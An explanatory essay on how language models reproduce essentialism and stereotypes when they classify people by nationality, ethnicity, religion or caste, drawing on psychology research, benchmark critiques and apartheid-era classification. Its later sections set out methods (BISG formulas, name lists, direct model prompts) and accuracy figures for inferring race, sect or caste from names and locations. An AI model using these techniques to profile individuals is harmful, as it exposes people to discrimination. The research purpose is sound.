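# Essentialism and stereotyping when language models classify people by cultural identity

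## What cultural identity, stereotypes and essentialism mean

Cultural-identity classification means automatically assigning a person to a nationality, ethnicity, religious community or other cultural group, often from text alone. Suppose a user pastes the message "Still at my aunt's for Diwali, will revert on Monday" into a chatbot and asks where its author is from. The chatbot may well answer India, which would be a reasonable guess, since Diwali is one of India's largest festivals and Indians writing in English often use "revert" to mean "reply". But Hindus in Mauritius, Trinidad and Fiji also celebrate Diwali, office workers in Singapore also use "revert" this way, and the author could be a Londoner whose grandparents left Gujarat, in western India, for Uganda.

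The chatbot in this example runs on a language model, a program that developers train on a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training teaches it to follow requests. The model can learn the link between Diwali and a country from the text it was trained on, so nobody has to write a rule for it.

In the example, the user asked for a classification and got a label that anyone can read and dispute. Models also guess cultural identity when nobody has asked. If the same author asked for dinner ideas, the model might use the same hints to suggest dal and leave out beef. The response would contain no label, and the author might never learn that the model had guessed.

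### Nationality, ethnicity, race, religion, caste and culture

The Londoner could truthfully answer the question "Where is the author from?" with London, Britain, Uganda or Gujarat. The usual words for identity overlap in everyday speech, but they refer to different things.

Nationality, strictly, is the legal tie between a person and a state, though people also use the word for the country where someone grew up. Ethnicity is membership of a group whose members see themselves as sharing ancestry and usually a language or a history. Kurds and Basques, for example, are ethnic groups without a state of their own. Race is a classification of people by ancestry and visible features such as skin colour, and its boundaries differ between societies. Religion can mean the faith a person holds or only the one their family raised them in. A caste is a ranked group, found mainly in South Asia, that people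 are born into and have traditionally married within. Culture is the loosest of the six terms and covers the practices, tastes, beliefs and manners that people pick up from those around them.

A person can hold several of these identities at once because each describes something different, such as citizenship, ancestry or way of life. The Londoner might be British by nationality, Gujarati by ethnicity, Jain by religion and English in most daily habits, and might care a great deal about one of these and hardly at all about the rest. From here on, cultural identity means a person's sense of belonging to one or more such groups, as that person would describe it. A one-word answer leaves out most of this, and choosing the word from a fixed list limits in advance which part can be included.

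### Psychological essentialism

In psychology, essentialism is the belief that the members of a group share a deep, fixed nature that makes them what they are and explains how they behave. In *Childhood Essentialism*, a review of some forty years of research, the developmental psychologist Susan Gelman (2025) stresses that the term describes how people think, not how the world is. She also calls the essence a placeholder, because people can be sure that something inside a tiger makes it a tiger without knowing what it is.

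Psychologists can't observe a placeholder directly, so they look for its effects. In one standard test, a child hears about a newborn rabbit that monkeys raise and that never sees another rabbit. The child is then asked whether the grown rabbit would rather have carrots or a banana. By age four or five, children tend to choose carrots. The same test can be used for groups of people, with a story about a baby from one group who grows up in another.

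In 1992, the psychologists Rothbart and Taylor described a mistake people make when they think this way about social groups, and *Lay Theories of Essentialism* (Demoulin, Leyens and Yzerbyt, 2006) sets out the argument. Tigers exist whatever humans want, whereas a hammer is an artefact, defined by what people use it for. Social groups are more like hammers because human convention makes them, but people often reason about them as they do about tigers. Gelman gives the example of caste, a social arrangement with a long history that can look natural and permanent to those who live inside it. Race is another example. Most Americans in one study wrongly agreed that two people of the same race will always be genetically more alike than two people of different races.

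The groups that people essentialise vary from place to place. Gelman reports that children aged eight to ten in Northern Ireland essentialised the division between Catholics and Protestants, mainly those in religiously segregated schools, while American children did not essentialise religion in the same way. In India, Brahmins, who rank high in the caste order, held more essentialist beliefs about caste than Dalits, who rank lowest. In integrated schools in Israel, Jewish and Arab children became less essentialist as they grew older, even as they became more aware of ethnicity. The Israeli result matters for any system that detects ethnicity because it shows that people can notice a group more without essentialising it more.

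Essentialism also has two parts, since people may see a group as natural, as uniform, or as both. Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst (2000) asked participants to rate 40 social categories on nine scales, including how sharp a category's boundaries are, whether members can leave it, how alike they are, and how much membership tells an observer about a person. Demoulin and colleagues summarise the ratings as falling along two dimensions. The first, "natural kind-ness", is the degree to which a category looks sharply bounded, unalterable and stable through history. The second, entitativity, is the degree to which a group looks uniform and informative, with a common core. Participants saw gender, race and ethnicity as natural, and religious groups, political groups and groups defined by sexual orientation as uniform. Stigmatised categories tended to score high on only one of the two dimensions.

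Demoulin and colleagues object that this design hardly measured belief in an essence. Only one of the nine scales, "inherence", concerned an underlying reality, and the analysis treated it as one dimension among the rest. They prefer to measure that belief separately, and they explain the two-way split by whether people can choose to belong. Categories that people cannot choose, such as ethnicity, look natural, while those that people join, such as a political camp, look uniform. Perceived choice did not directly affect how much essence observers ascribed to a group. Researchers also disagree about whether there are two components. Gelman lists five competing inventories and notes that statistical analyses of adults' answers require at least two or three. A portrayal can encourage one component without the others. A text that makes all Sikhs sound alike, for example, encourages belief in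 the group's uniformity even if it says nothing about birth or ancestry.

### One sentence in three versions

Essentialism is easy to confuse with stereotyping, and both with ordinary statistics. Take coffee and Italians, with an invented survey:

- "Seven in ten Italians in the survey drink coffee every day."
- "Marco is Italian, so he drinks coffee every day."
- "Marco drinks coffee every day because it is in his nature as an Italian, and he would do so even if a family in Seoul had adopted him at birth."

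The survey sentence is a statistical generalisation. It states a quantity, a better survey could correct it, and it allows that three in ten Italians don't fit the pattern. It gives some evidence about Marco until better evidence is available, such as the fact that he always orders tea. A stereotype is a generalisation that people apply to a group's members regardless of what they know about them individually. Someone who says "Marco is Italian, so he drinks coffee every day" is therefore stereotyping if knowing that he always orders tea wouldn't change their mind. The sentence about Seoul adds the claim that something in Marco, which his upbringing could not have changed, causes him to drink coffee.

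Any of the three can occur without the others. Someone may stereotype Italians as coffee drinkers but attribute this entirely to habit. It is also possible to feel that Italians share something profound without being able to name a single trait, as the idea of a placeholder allows. Gelman therefore treats essentialism and stereotyping as separate concepts, although she reports that essentialist beliefs predict stereotyping and prejudice in adults.

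The adoption test has a weakness when applied to culture, because it treats an essence as inborn. *Causal Heterogeneity in Social Essentialism* (Gallagher, 2021) argues that people can also base an essence on shared experience, believing that growing up in a group changes a person permanently. Participants chose adjectives to describe individuals who had moved from one group to another. The stereotype of the former group still predicted their choices for race, religion, political ideology and eating habits, but not for gender or wealth. In a follow-up, participants were more likely to say that a person still belonged to the old group when the change was religious rather than political, and when it happened later in life. On this view, a convert remains partly what they were, for reasons unrelated to genes. Beliefs about cultural groups may often take this form, which a test that measures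 only beliefs about birth would miss.

### Experiments on generic statements

People seldom state any of the three versions so carefully. They say "Italians love coffee", which linguists call a generic statement, meaning a claim about a kind with no stated quantity. The grammar doesn't specify how many Italians must love coffee for the statement to be true. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) contrast two generics that English speakers accept: "insects have six legs", which holds for almost all insects, and "mosquitoes carry malaria", which holds for fewer than one mosquito in a hundred.

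People also accept generics about social groups when the claim is true of only a minority of the group. In *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025) write that people who learn that 25% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans support affirmative action reject "most Democrats support affirmative action" but accept "Democrats support affirmative action", because the view is more common among Democrats than Republicans. But people who hear a new generic tend to assume that it is true of many members of the group. So a speaker can assert a generic on weak evidence and a listener can draw a strong conclusion from it, without either of them misunderstanding English.

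Pointing out exceptions does little to counter a stereotype like "Scots are drunkards", because one sober Scot disproves only the stronger claim that all Scots are drunkards. Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, asked crowdworkers to act as content moderators and choose among replies to such stereotypes. Replies that listed exceptions were the least popular. The workers most often chose replies of the form "lots of people can be drunkards", which deny that the trait sets the group apart. The study did not test whether any reply changes people's minds.

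The best-known experiment on whether generic wording can by itself produce essentialist belief is by Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012). It used an invented group, the Zarpies, so that no participant could have prior opinions about them. In studies of this design, which Rhodes and colleagues review, participants meet a series of individual Zarpies, each with some odd trait. Some participants hear a generic with each one ("Zarpies love to eat flowers"), while others hear a specific label ("This Zarpie loves to eat flowers") or no label ("This one loves to eat flowers"). The individuals and their traits are the same in every condition. Although none of the sentences mentioned birth, participants who heard generics more often concluded that Zarpies are born loving flowers and will grow up to love them wherever they live, that Zarpies in general share the taste, and that a Zarpie could not prefer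 crackers. The effect appeared in children and adults and lasted at least several days.

The 2012 study also found that parents whom the researchers had led to think of a group in essentialist terms used more generics when talking to their children about it. Because hearing generics also fosters essentialist beliefs, parents can pass these beliefs on to their children without stating them.

Rhodes and colleagues attribute the effect to what a generic implies about the category. A child who hears "Zarpies" used for the whole kind infers that the kind really exists and that the speaker thinks it worth generalising about. In an experiment that supports this, some children heard two speakers disagree over a trait ("Zarpies have striped hair", "No they don't!"), while others heard the second speaker accept the trait and object only to the generalisation ("No, this Zarpie has striped hair"). The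 first group essentialised more, even though they had learned no settled fact about Zarpies. Well-meant generics carry the same risk. In *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, a study of 192 parents talking with children aged three to five, parents' generics about gender predicted essentialist beliefs in the children even when the content was neutral or ran against the stereotype. Unlike the Zarpie experiments, this study shows only a correlation.

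The most serious challenge comes from Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*. They introduced 240 American children aged four to nine to another invented group, the Vawnsies, always using generics. Half the children heard biological traits ("Vawnsies have freckles on their feet") and half heard cultural ones, such as a belief that stones can come alive. When asked whether an individual had a trait "because" he or she was a Vawnsie, children said yes 87% of the time, with little difference between the two sets of traits. When asked whether a Vawnsie baby raised by an American woman would have the traits, they said yes 65% of the time for biological traits but only 27% for cultural ones. Four- and five-year-olds did not yet distinguish the two sets, but they leaned towards upbringing for both. Generics had led the children to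 see the Vawnsies as a real kind of people, but most did not think the cultural traits were inborn.

Rhodes and colleagues, replying to an earlier study of adults by Noyes and Keil, argue that essentialism has several components and that a null result on one does not show that generics have no effect on the others. They also cite an experiment in which children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are taught to paint it. Children who heard this as a generic still judged the group more innate and less flexible than those who heard it about a single Zarpie. The two findings are compatible because Noyes and Keil compared one kind of generic with another and did not ask any group the adoption question after specific wording. A cultural generic may therefore raise belief in inborn traits even if that belief remains low.

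In later work, Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues gave participants generic, quantified or specific statements about new categories, and generics again led to more essentialist ratings than the other wordings. Explaining a group's traits by outside circumstances can weaken the effect. *When Generic Language does not Promote Psychological Essentialism* reports that 223 children aged three to eight made fewer essentialist assumptions when they understood a trait as the product of stable external constraints. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge that most research on how generics lead to essentialism has used children from the racial majority and from financially comfortable families in the United States. Also, people already have opinions about real groups, unlike Zarpies. Gelman says that children learn from labels and generics which groups to apply essentialism to, but that this language does not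 create essentialism.

For cultural groups, the narrower claim is well supported: wording alone can lead people to see a group as a real type of person and to explain its members' behaviour by their membership. Whether people also think the behaviour is inborn depends on their age and on what they hear.

In all these experiments, the listeners were interpreting a speaker. Children who heard that Zarpies are good at painting inferred that another group, the Gorps, are not, but they did so reliably only when they thought the speaker knew both groups. A classifier that returns "India" for a message about Diwali maps words to a label. It needs no belief in essences to do this, and it has no opinion of Indians to convey. People who read its answers may still think it is well informed. How, then, could such a system strengthen essentialist beliefs in the people who use it and the people it classifies?

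## How a fixed list of labels turns culture into a property of a person

A developer influences the result before the classifier processes any text, by deciding which labels it can return. Suppose it must label each person British, Indian or Ugandan. A Londoner whose grandparents left Gujarat for Uganda could reasonably claim all three. Any one of these labels would be true, but people who see only that label can't tell what it leaves out. If the label is then stored in a database column beside age and postcode, it looks like another fixed fact about the person.

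### What a score of 0.5 means

Most classifiers work out a score for every label before they return an answer. In a single-label design, the developer assumes that exactly one label is right, and each score is the estimated probability that a given label is the right one. With K labels, the scores must add up to one:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = 1

A score of 0.5 for British and 0.5 for Indian therefore means that the classifier rates both labels as equally likely to be the correct one, not that the person is half British and half Indian. The scores can't express belonging to both, because they must add up to one and full confidence in both labels would need a total of two.

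In a multi-label design, the classifier answers a separate yes-or-no question for each label, so the scores don't have to add up to one. In a free-text design, a language model describes the person in words, without a list of labels. The table gives invented results for two authors, one who is either British or Indian, though the message doesn't reveal which, and one who is both.

| Design | Author who is one or the other | Author who is both |
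|---|---|---|
| Single-label | British 0.5, Indian 0.5 | British 0.5, Indian 0.5 |
| Multi-label | British 0.5, Indian 0.5 | British 0.95, Indian 0.95 |
| Free text | "British or Indian, but the message doesn't show which" | "British, from a Gujarati family" |

The single-label scores are the same for the author who is either British or Indian and the author who is both. A longer message might settle which label fits the first author, but for the second it would only push the scores towards whichever part of their life it was about. If every person in the training data has one label, somebody also had to choose a label for each person with two backgrounds, and the classifier learns those choices.

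Multi-label scores solve this problem, but the model still can't label the Londoner Gujarati or Jain unless the developer included those labels. The scores also don't show how the identities relate to each other. A British citizen with Indian grandparents and an Indian citizen who moved to Leeds last year could receive the same two high scores. Free text can record all of this, but nobody can count ten thousand different descriptions without first sorting them into categories, which tends to bring back a fixed list.

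Researchers who test what models know about cultures also choose between closed and open answers. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, reports that open questions can lead to different conclusions from multiple-choice ones, because a fixed set of answers can't record partial knowledge or a plausible alternative.

### Why the labels are so often countries

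Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, examined 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality to separate one culture from another. Researchers do this mostly for practical reasons. Countries have agreed names, and large surveys of values publish their results by country, so a researcher can cover dozens of "cultures" with existing data. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), who surveyed more than 375 papers in *CultureMine*, also describe researchers giving up precision for convenience, and warn that proxies such as language and nationality can make culture look fixed or homogeneous.

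Researchers who use these proxies often know their weaknesses. In about 37% of the papers that Zhou and colleagues examined, the researchers criticised their own choice of proxy. But in 40%, they said they had covered too few cultures, and the easiest way to cover more is to add countries.

In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) closely examined 20 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, and faulted six for treating countries as cultures. One of the six, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another, LLM-GLOBE, treats Arabic as the language of one "Middle Eastern culture". AlKhamissi and colleagues also object to benchmarks that treat the majority's answer as correct and discard disagreement as noise. Combining a country label with a majority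 answer makes a group look uniform, and seeing a group as uniform is one of the two components of essentialist belief.

A longer list with finer labels would answer part of this criticism. Zhou and colleagues doubt it would be enough, because they think identity partly takes shape while people talk. They cite an exchange between two Latina students at an American high school, recorded by the linguist Norma Mendoza-Denton. Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia is looking at, and Patricia answers in English that Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough to use with her. Lupe was claiming to be authentically Mexican, and Patricia was rejecting the claim. A classifier that labelled both girls "Mexican" might well be right about their families, but the label would leave out their disagreement.

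Zhou and colleagues make a related objection to projects that collect cultural "facts" from online discussion, usually in the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted". Someone who writes online that people from the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop" gives evidence of what people believe about Midwesterners, whereas a Midwesterner who uses the word gives evidence of how Midwesterners speak. Such beliefs can become outdated, as with the idea of an "authentic" Pittsburgher, which goes back to the city's immigrant and industrial past although many residents now work in health care or higher education.

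Zhou and colleagues conclude that these projects can capture only stereotypes. They use the word as linguists do, for an association that people openly comment on, and such an association may be accurate. Their argument shows only that the collected statements record a group's reputation and leave out whatever nobody thinks to remark on.

Neither group of critics wants to drop the country label altogether. AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep nationality as one of several layers, alongside local and diasporic ties. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers stop pursuing general cultural competence for now and specify which application they are building and for whom. They note that for a chatbot that gives health advice, it may be more useful to group users by how much medicine they understand than by nationality.

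### Peoples on both sides of a border

Social scientists use the term "methodological nationalism" for treating the nation-state as the natural container of social life. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, tested whether language models do the same. They studied nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, including the Dai, the Wa, the Hani and the Jingpo. They wrote a reference card for each people from scholarly sources, and readers with community ties or regional expertise reviewed the cards.

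The researchers asked two models eleven open questions about each people in both English and Chinese, which produced 396 answers. The models were GPT-5.1, from the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some questions were general, such as a request to describe the history of the Dai. Others concerned belonging, such as whether a person can be both Dai and Thai. The researchers also paired each open question with a yes-or-no question about a matching cross-border fact, which they asked separately so that it couldn't give the model a hint.

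Each open answer received one to three points on each of four criteria:

- whether it described ties across the border;
- whether it treated identity as fluid or as a fixed category;
- whether it presented traditions on the two sides as related;
- whether its main subject was the community or a nation-state.

The total score ranged from 4 to 12, and factual mistakes did not lower it. Another language model, Claude Sonnet, scored the answers. To check its scoring, nine people trained in ethnology, each a member of one of the communities, scored 16 answers apiece. Their agreement with the model was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

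The researchers then read the low-scoring answers and described five recurring forms of what they call identity ossification, the reduction of a cross-border identity to a single, fixed national one. At least one of the five appeared in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and in 62.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's Chinese answers. One of DeepSeek's Chinese answers, which scored 4, described the Wa at length as a Chinese minority and never mentioned Wa State in Myanmar. The percentages depend on how the researchers defined the five forms, because they are based on whether a form appeared and not on a score cut-off.

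A lack of knowledge about the people across the border doesn't seem to explain the models' open answers. If it did, those answers should have scored higher when the model got the matching yes-or-no question right. They averaged 8.50 when it was right and 8.35 when it was wrong, a difference well within chance. In one case, a model answered yes when asked whether the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, then wrote in its open answer that there was no cross-border connection. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more models and a different scoring model, and again found no significant difference.

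A yes-or-no question already includes the connection, so the model only has to confirm it, whereas its answer to an open question also depends on how it identifies the subject. If the model begins by calling the Wa one of China's ethnic minorities, it can easily go on to describe life in Yunnan, China, and may never mention Myanmar.

Sun and colleagues connect this frame to the 1950s, when the Chinese state began sorting its population into official ethnic categories, or *minzu*, of which it now recognises 56. The category "Dai" covers several Tai-speaking groups in China, while related groups across the border go by other names, such as Shan in Myanmar and Lao in Laos. If most Chinese writing about these peoples uses the official categories, a model trained on that writing may reproduce them without being told to. The models in this study were given no list of permitted answers, yet many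 of their answers followed the official categories.

This history is plausible, but the study could not test it because the researchers saw only the models' answers, not their training data. All nine peoples also have an official Chinese category, so the study can't separate the effect of asking in Chinese from the effect of having a ready-made Chinese label. The scores are also noisy. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and DeepSeek gave the same answer on all three attempts to only 72% of the Chinese questions. This noise could hide a modest effect of knowledge, but it would not explain the Hani case, in which the model confirmed a connection and then denied it.

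### What classification does to the people classified

Official categories can also change the lives of the people they describe. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) examines how this happened in apartheid South Africa. From 1950 the law required the state to classify everyone by race, and the classification determined where people could live and work. There were four main groups: European, Asiatic, "native", and "coloured", the official term for people of mixed ancestry. Nobody had a scientific definition of these groups. Officials went by appearance and "general acceptance", which in practice meant questioning neighbours, feeling earlobes and asking people whether they slept on the floor or in a bed.

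People with two backgrounds suffered most from being assigned a single race. The child of an Indian father and an African mother might grow up in an Indian area, then be classed as African on an identity card at sixteen and have to leave home. Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician with a coloured father and a white mother, had received his fifth racial classification by the age of fifty, after marriages and moves between neighbourhoods. Bowker and Star call the way such a system twists a life that doesn't fit it "torque".

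Those who appealed waited fourteen months on average. A child whose family was contesting a coloured classification could not attend a white school, but going to a coloured school could later count as evidence that the child was coloured. One girl in Cape Town studied by correspondence for eight years to avoid creating that evidence. The classification was therefore partly self-confirming, because it pushed people into the way of life that officials then took as proof. A language model that classifies people can go wrong in the same way if its evidence about them includes the effects of earlier labels.

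Bowker and Star also describe how such categories come to look natural, a process they call naturalisation. As more forms, records and procedures depend on a category, people forget that somebody made a political decision to create it. Naturalisation resembles psychological essentialism, except that it begins with office routines.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a broader effect in his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* (2006). People respond to how experts classify them, and their responses change the group the experts were trying to describe, so the experts revise the classification. Hacking calls this the looping effect and says it makes people "moving targets". His main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who had two or three personalities. Within a decade patients had seventeen on average, therapists were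 encouraging them to find more, and the larger numbers had become part of the standard description.

Hacking breaks such a case down into five elements: the classification, the people it covers, the institutions that use it, what those institutions teach about it, and the experts who produce that knowledge. He doesn't claim that the people were pretending or that every such category is an invention. He writes that there were probably a few people before 1950 whom doctors would later have called high-functioning autists, but they could not think of themselves that way or live among others as such.

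The essay is about medicine and the social sciences, so applying it to language models is an extension. Hacking mentions a rival view on which people change because of how others treat them, whether or not they know about the label. A chatbot's silent guesses could cause looping in this way, even though people can't react to a label they never see. If a recipe app took the Londoner for Indian and suggested only Indian dishes, the Londoner might cook more of them, write about them more often, and become easier to classify as Indian. An observer who saw the classifier improve could easily take this as a sign that it had found something fixed.

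### Using categories without believing in essences

None of these writers concludes that people should stop classifying one another. Bowker and Star say that every category unavoidably favours one point of view and silences another, which they call "not bad, but dangerous". Hacking points out that school bureaucracies use categories to find children who need extra help. Chakraborty and colleagues treat the proxies in their field as modelling choices that a researcher makes for particular purposes and can state and defend. Findings from Israel's integrated schools also support this position, since awareness of ethnicity rose there while essentialism fell.

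Groups also use categories for their own ends. In 1997 the United States government decided to let people choose more than one race in its official statistics, in effect replacing a single-label design with a multi-label one. Multiracial people and their families had marched on Washington over the issue. Many African American and Hispanic civil rights organisations opposed the change and called it a "whitewash". They feared losing distinctions that mattered for policy, such as those needed to detect discrimination. The two sides disagreed about what the statistics were for, and neither had to believe in racial essences to hold its position.

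Hacking gives the example of gay men and lesbians, who took back control of a category that doctors and courts had used against them. Even under apartheid, one man whom officials would normally have classed as coloured reportedly persuaded them to class him as African so that he could go on trading in an African area.

People who choose a category for a purpose can remember that purpose more easily than people who see only the result. A developer may know that "Indian" means "used expressions common in Indian English", while the person reading the output sees only the word "Indian". In the Zarpie experiments, hearing generic statements about a group was enough to make listeners treat it as a real kind of person. A label from a trusted source may encourage a similar inference, even though it is not a generic statement.

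### Keeping the topic in view

Keeping a label together with the context in which it was useful can limit that inference. Caplan, Chakraborty and Goldwasser (2025), in *SPLITS! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale*, built a dataset on this principle and named social essentialism as a risk they wanted to counter. It contains 9.7 million Reddit posts from 2012 to 2018, divided by six groups and 89 topics. The groups are Black users, Jewish users, Catholics, teachers, construction workers, and a combined group of Hindus, Sikhs and Jains. Researchers can compare how two groups discuss the same topic, or how one group's language changes between topics.

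To find members of a group, Caplan and colleagues first looked for forums that hardly anyone else would use, such as one for Catholic dating. They then gave each user a score:

group-ness(u) = Σ log(1 + c)

Here c is the number of posts by user u in one of the group's forums, and the sum runs over all of those forums. Because of the logarithm, users who spread their posts across several forums score higher than users who make the same number of posts in one. With natural logarithms, thirty posts in one forum give a score of about 3.4, while ten posts in each of three forums give about 7.2. Above a certain threshold, users with higher scores were more likely to state outright that they belonged to the group.

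Dividing posts by topic affects the results. Caplan and colleagues counted posts containing features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. Among Black users, the share was 3.16% in posts about hip-hop but only 0.33% in posts about professional matters. Among the other users, it was 2.00% and 0.23%. The gap between topics was much larger than the gap between groups, and a comparison by group alone would have hidden this. Caplan and colleagues did not test whether people who see results by topic think in a less essentialist way.

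Caplan and colleagues prohibit using the data to score or judge individuals, and they acknowledge that their method may exaggerate differences between groups because it selects people who are unusually active in forums about their identity. The six groups are also still a list of labels. A Jain Londoner would share a label with Hindus and Sikhs, and the dataset isn't designed for studying people who belong to two groups at once. They tried to add Korean users as a seventh group but gave up because they could not find forums that were exclusive enough. The method works best for people who gather apart from everyone else and has the most trouble finding those who move between communities.

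## What language models read from names, dialect and writing style

The ten-word message about Diwali contains two cues (features of a text from which a model can infer identity): the festival and the verb "revert". A name in a signature would have been a third. A cue is evidence of someone's background only if it is more common in one group than in others, so a classifier needs some record of how common it is in each group.

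### How a model learns the associations

A language model learns to associate names and habits with groups as it learns to predict text. Obituaries, news reports and encyclopedia articles often put a person's name next to a nationality or religion, as in "the Armenian composer Aram Khachaturian". A model that links surnames ending in "-ian" with the word "Armenian" will predict such phrases more accurately, so training strengthens the link. Habits become linked to groups in the same way. For example, travel guides and jokes mention espresso near the word "Italian". Some of this text describes what Italians do and some repeats what other people believe about them, and training does not separate the two.

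Researchers can measure these links using embeddings, the long lists of numbers that models use to represent words and phrases. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes using embeddings to choose names for an experiment. The researchers averaged the embeddings of phrases such as "Arab person" to get a reference point for each of five groups. They scored every name by its similarity to one group's reference point minus its similarity to the next closest. A name scores high if it is close to only one reference point and zero if it is equally close to two.

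### Surname and address: the BISG formula

Researchers inferred race from names long before language models existed. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname with their place of residence. It needs one table with the racial make-up of the people who hold each surname, and another with the share of each racial group that lives in each area. For a group r, a surname s and a place g, the formula is:

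P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". As *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) explains, the researcher multiplies the two quantities for each group, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose 60% of the people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. A person with that surname lives in an area where 0.1% of all members of A and 0.4% of all members of B live.

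- Group A: 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006
- Group B: 0.40 × 0.004 = 0.0016
- Probability of B: 0.0016 ÷ (0.0006 + 0.0016) ≈ 73%

The same result follows from counting people. If 10,000 people have the surname, 6,000 belong to A and 4,000 to B. The area should contain six of those from A and sixteen from B, so B accounts for 16 of the 22, or 73%.

This count is right only if people with the surname are spread across the country in the same way as the rest of their group. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) points out that this assumption can fail within a broad category. The census counts Americans of Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese descent all as Asian, but they often have different surnames and live in different places. The 2020 surname table also lists only 156,620 surnames, held by about 90% of the population. For everyone else, the estimate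 depends on place alone.

An example in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives a person named Diaz in one Californian postcode an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) treats each person as belonging to a single category, so these figures express uncertainty about which category applies, not mixed ancestry.

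### Replacing the surname table with lists

Most countries don't publish a table of surnames by ethnic group. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) instead uses lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. In the paper's main tests, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash supplied up to 1,000 surnames per group.

Checking whether a name is on a list would not be enough. The model's list of Asian surnames included "Lee", yet most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. The researchers therefore use the lists only to sort names into clusters. They train a classifier to estimate, from a name's embedding, how likely the name is to be on each list, and they group names with similar estimates. They then work out from geography who holds the names in each cluster. For a cluster b in a place g:

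P(b | g) = Σ P(b | r) × P(r | g)

The sum runs over all groups. Suppose one district is 90% A and 10% B, and another is half and half. In the first district, 12% of residents have a name from a certain cluster, and in the second, 20% do. The only pair of shares that fits both districts is 10% of A and 30% of B. With these shares, the researchers can calculate the probability that a person belongs to each group, much as BISG does.

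In Florida and North Carolina, the method nearly matched standard BISG for white voters but did worse for Black and Asian voters. Chasalow and colleagues also used it to tell Chinese from Japanese residents in the 1900 American census, where 81% of people with a surname on the Chinese list were not Asian. Fay, Law and Hay, for example, are spellings of Cantonese names but also English, Scottish or German surnames.

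### Asking a language model directly

A researcher can also ask a model directly instead of using the tables. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (January 2026), Dasanaike tested a prompt that gave a name and a location, asked for the person's race or ethnicity, and told the model to return only one of the listed categories. The prompt contained no examples of correctly labelled names.

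For the American tests, Dasanaike drew 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with 2,500 each of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters per state. The voters had stated their race when they registered, so Dasanaike could score the answers against self-reports. Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified 83.8% of the Florida voters from their full name and county, while BISG correctly classified 68.2% from their surname and county. In North Carolina the figures were 83.5% and 68.9%.

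The equal group sizes put BISG at a disadvantage because they give extra weight to the groups on which it does worst. Gemini also had the voters' first and middle names, which standard BISG does not use. In October, Dasanaike (2026) added a version of BISG that uses them to *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*. The table gives each method's recall, which is the share of Florida voters in each group that it labelled correctly.

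| Florida voters | Gemini 3 Flash | BISG, surname and county | BISG with first and middle names |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Black | 81.7% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| Asian | 72.8% | 48.5% | 60.4% |
| All | 83.8% | 68.2% | 78.0% |

With the extra names, Gemini's lead shrinks from about 16 points to 6, and BISG does slightly better than Gemini for white and Hispanic voters. Gemini's remaining lead comes from Black and Asian voters. First names help particularly with Black voters, because they share many surnames with white voters.

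Dasanaike's October tests make it unlikely that the models score well mainly because they memorised the voter files. The models still beat BISG in Alabama and South Carolina, whose files have never been posted publicly, and they remained accurate for invented names and for people who registered after the models' training ended.

Of 35 models, 30 beat standard BISG in all four states, but at the lowest reasoning settings only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the version of BISG that also uses first and middle names in all four. Longer reasoning sometimes made a model less accurate. With reasoning set to high, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a balanced sample as white and got 33% right, compared with 73% when reasoning was off.

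### Why accuracy varies so much between groups

Lebanon's voter roll records each voter's religious sect. In the January study, Dasanaike gave the models 500 names from each of the seven largest sects. Gemini 3 Flash identified the correct sect 64.3% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 97.4% for Armenian Orthodox voters, 86.4% for Shia voters (whose names often include Hussein or Ali), 55.2% for Druze voters, and 12.2% for voters listed as Roman Catholic.

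Armenian surnames are easy to recognise, but the smaller Arab Christian sects share many surnames with larger ones. In the October study, Gemini's accuracy for the Roman Catholic group, which the study calls Greek Catholics, rose to 34.2%, still far below its 97.2% for Armenian Orthodox voters.

India provides a closer comparison because the same legal categories apply in different states. Some seats in parliament are reserved for Scheduled Castes, the official term for historically disadvantaged Dalit communities, and others for Scheduled Tribes, which are Indigenous communities. Gemini correctly sorted 129 of the 130 members from these seats into the two categories. Members of parliament are public figures, so Gemini may have recognised some of them.

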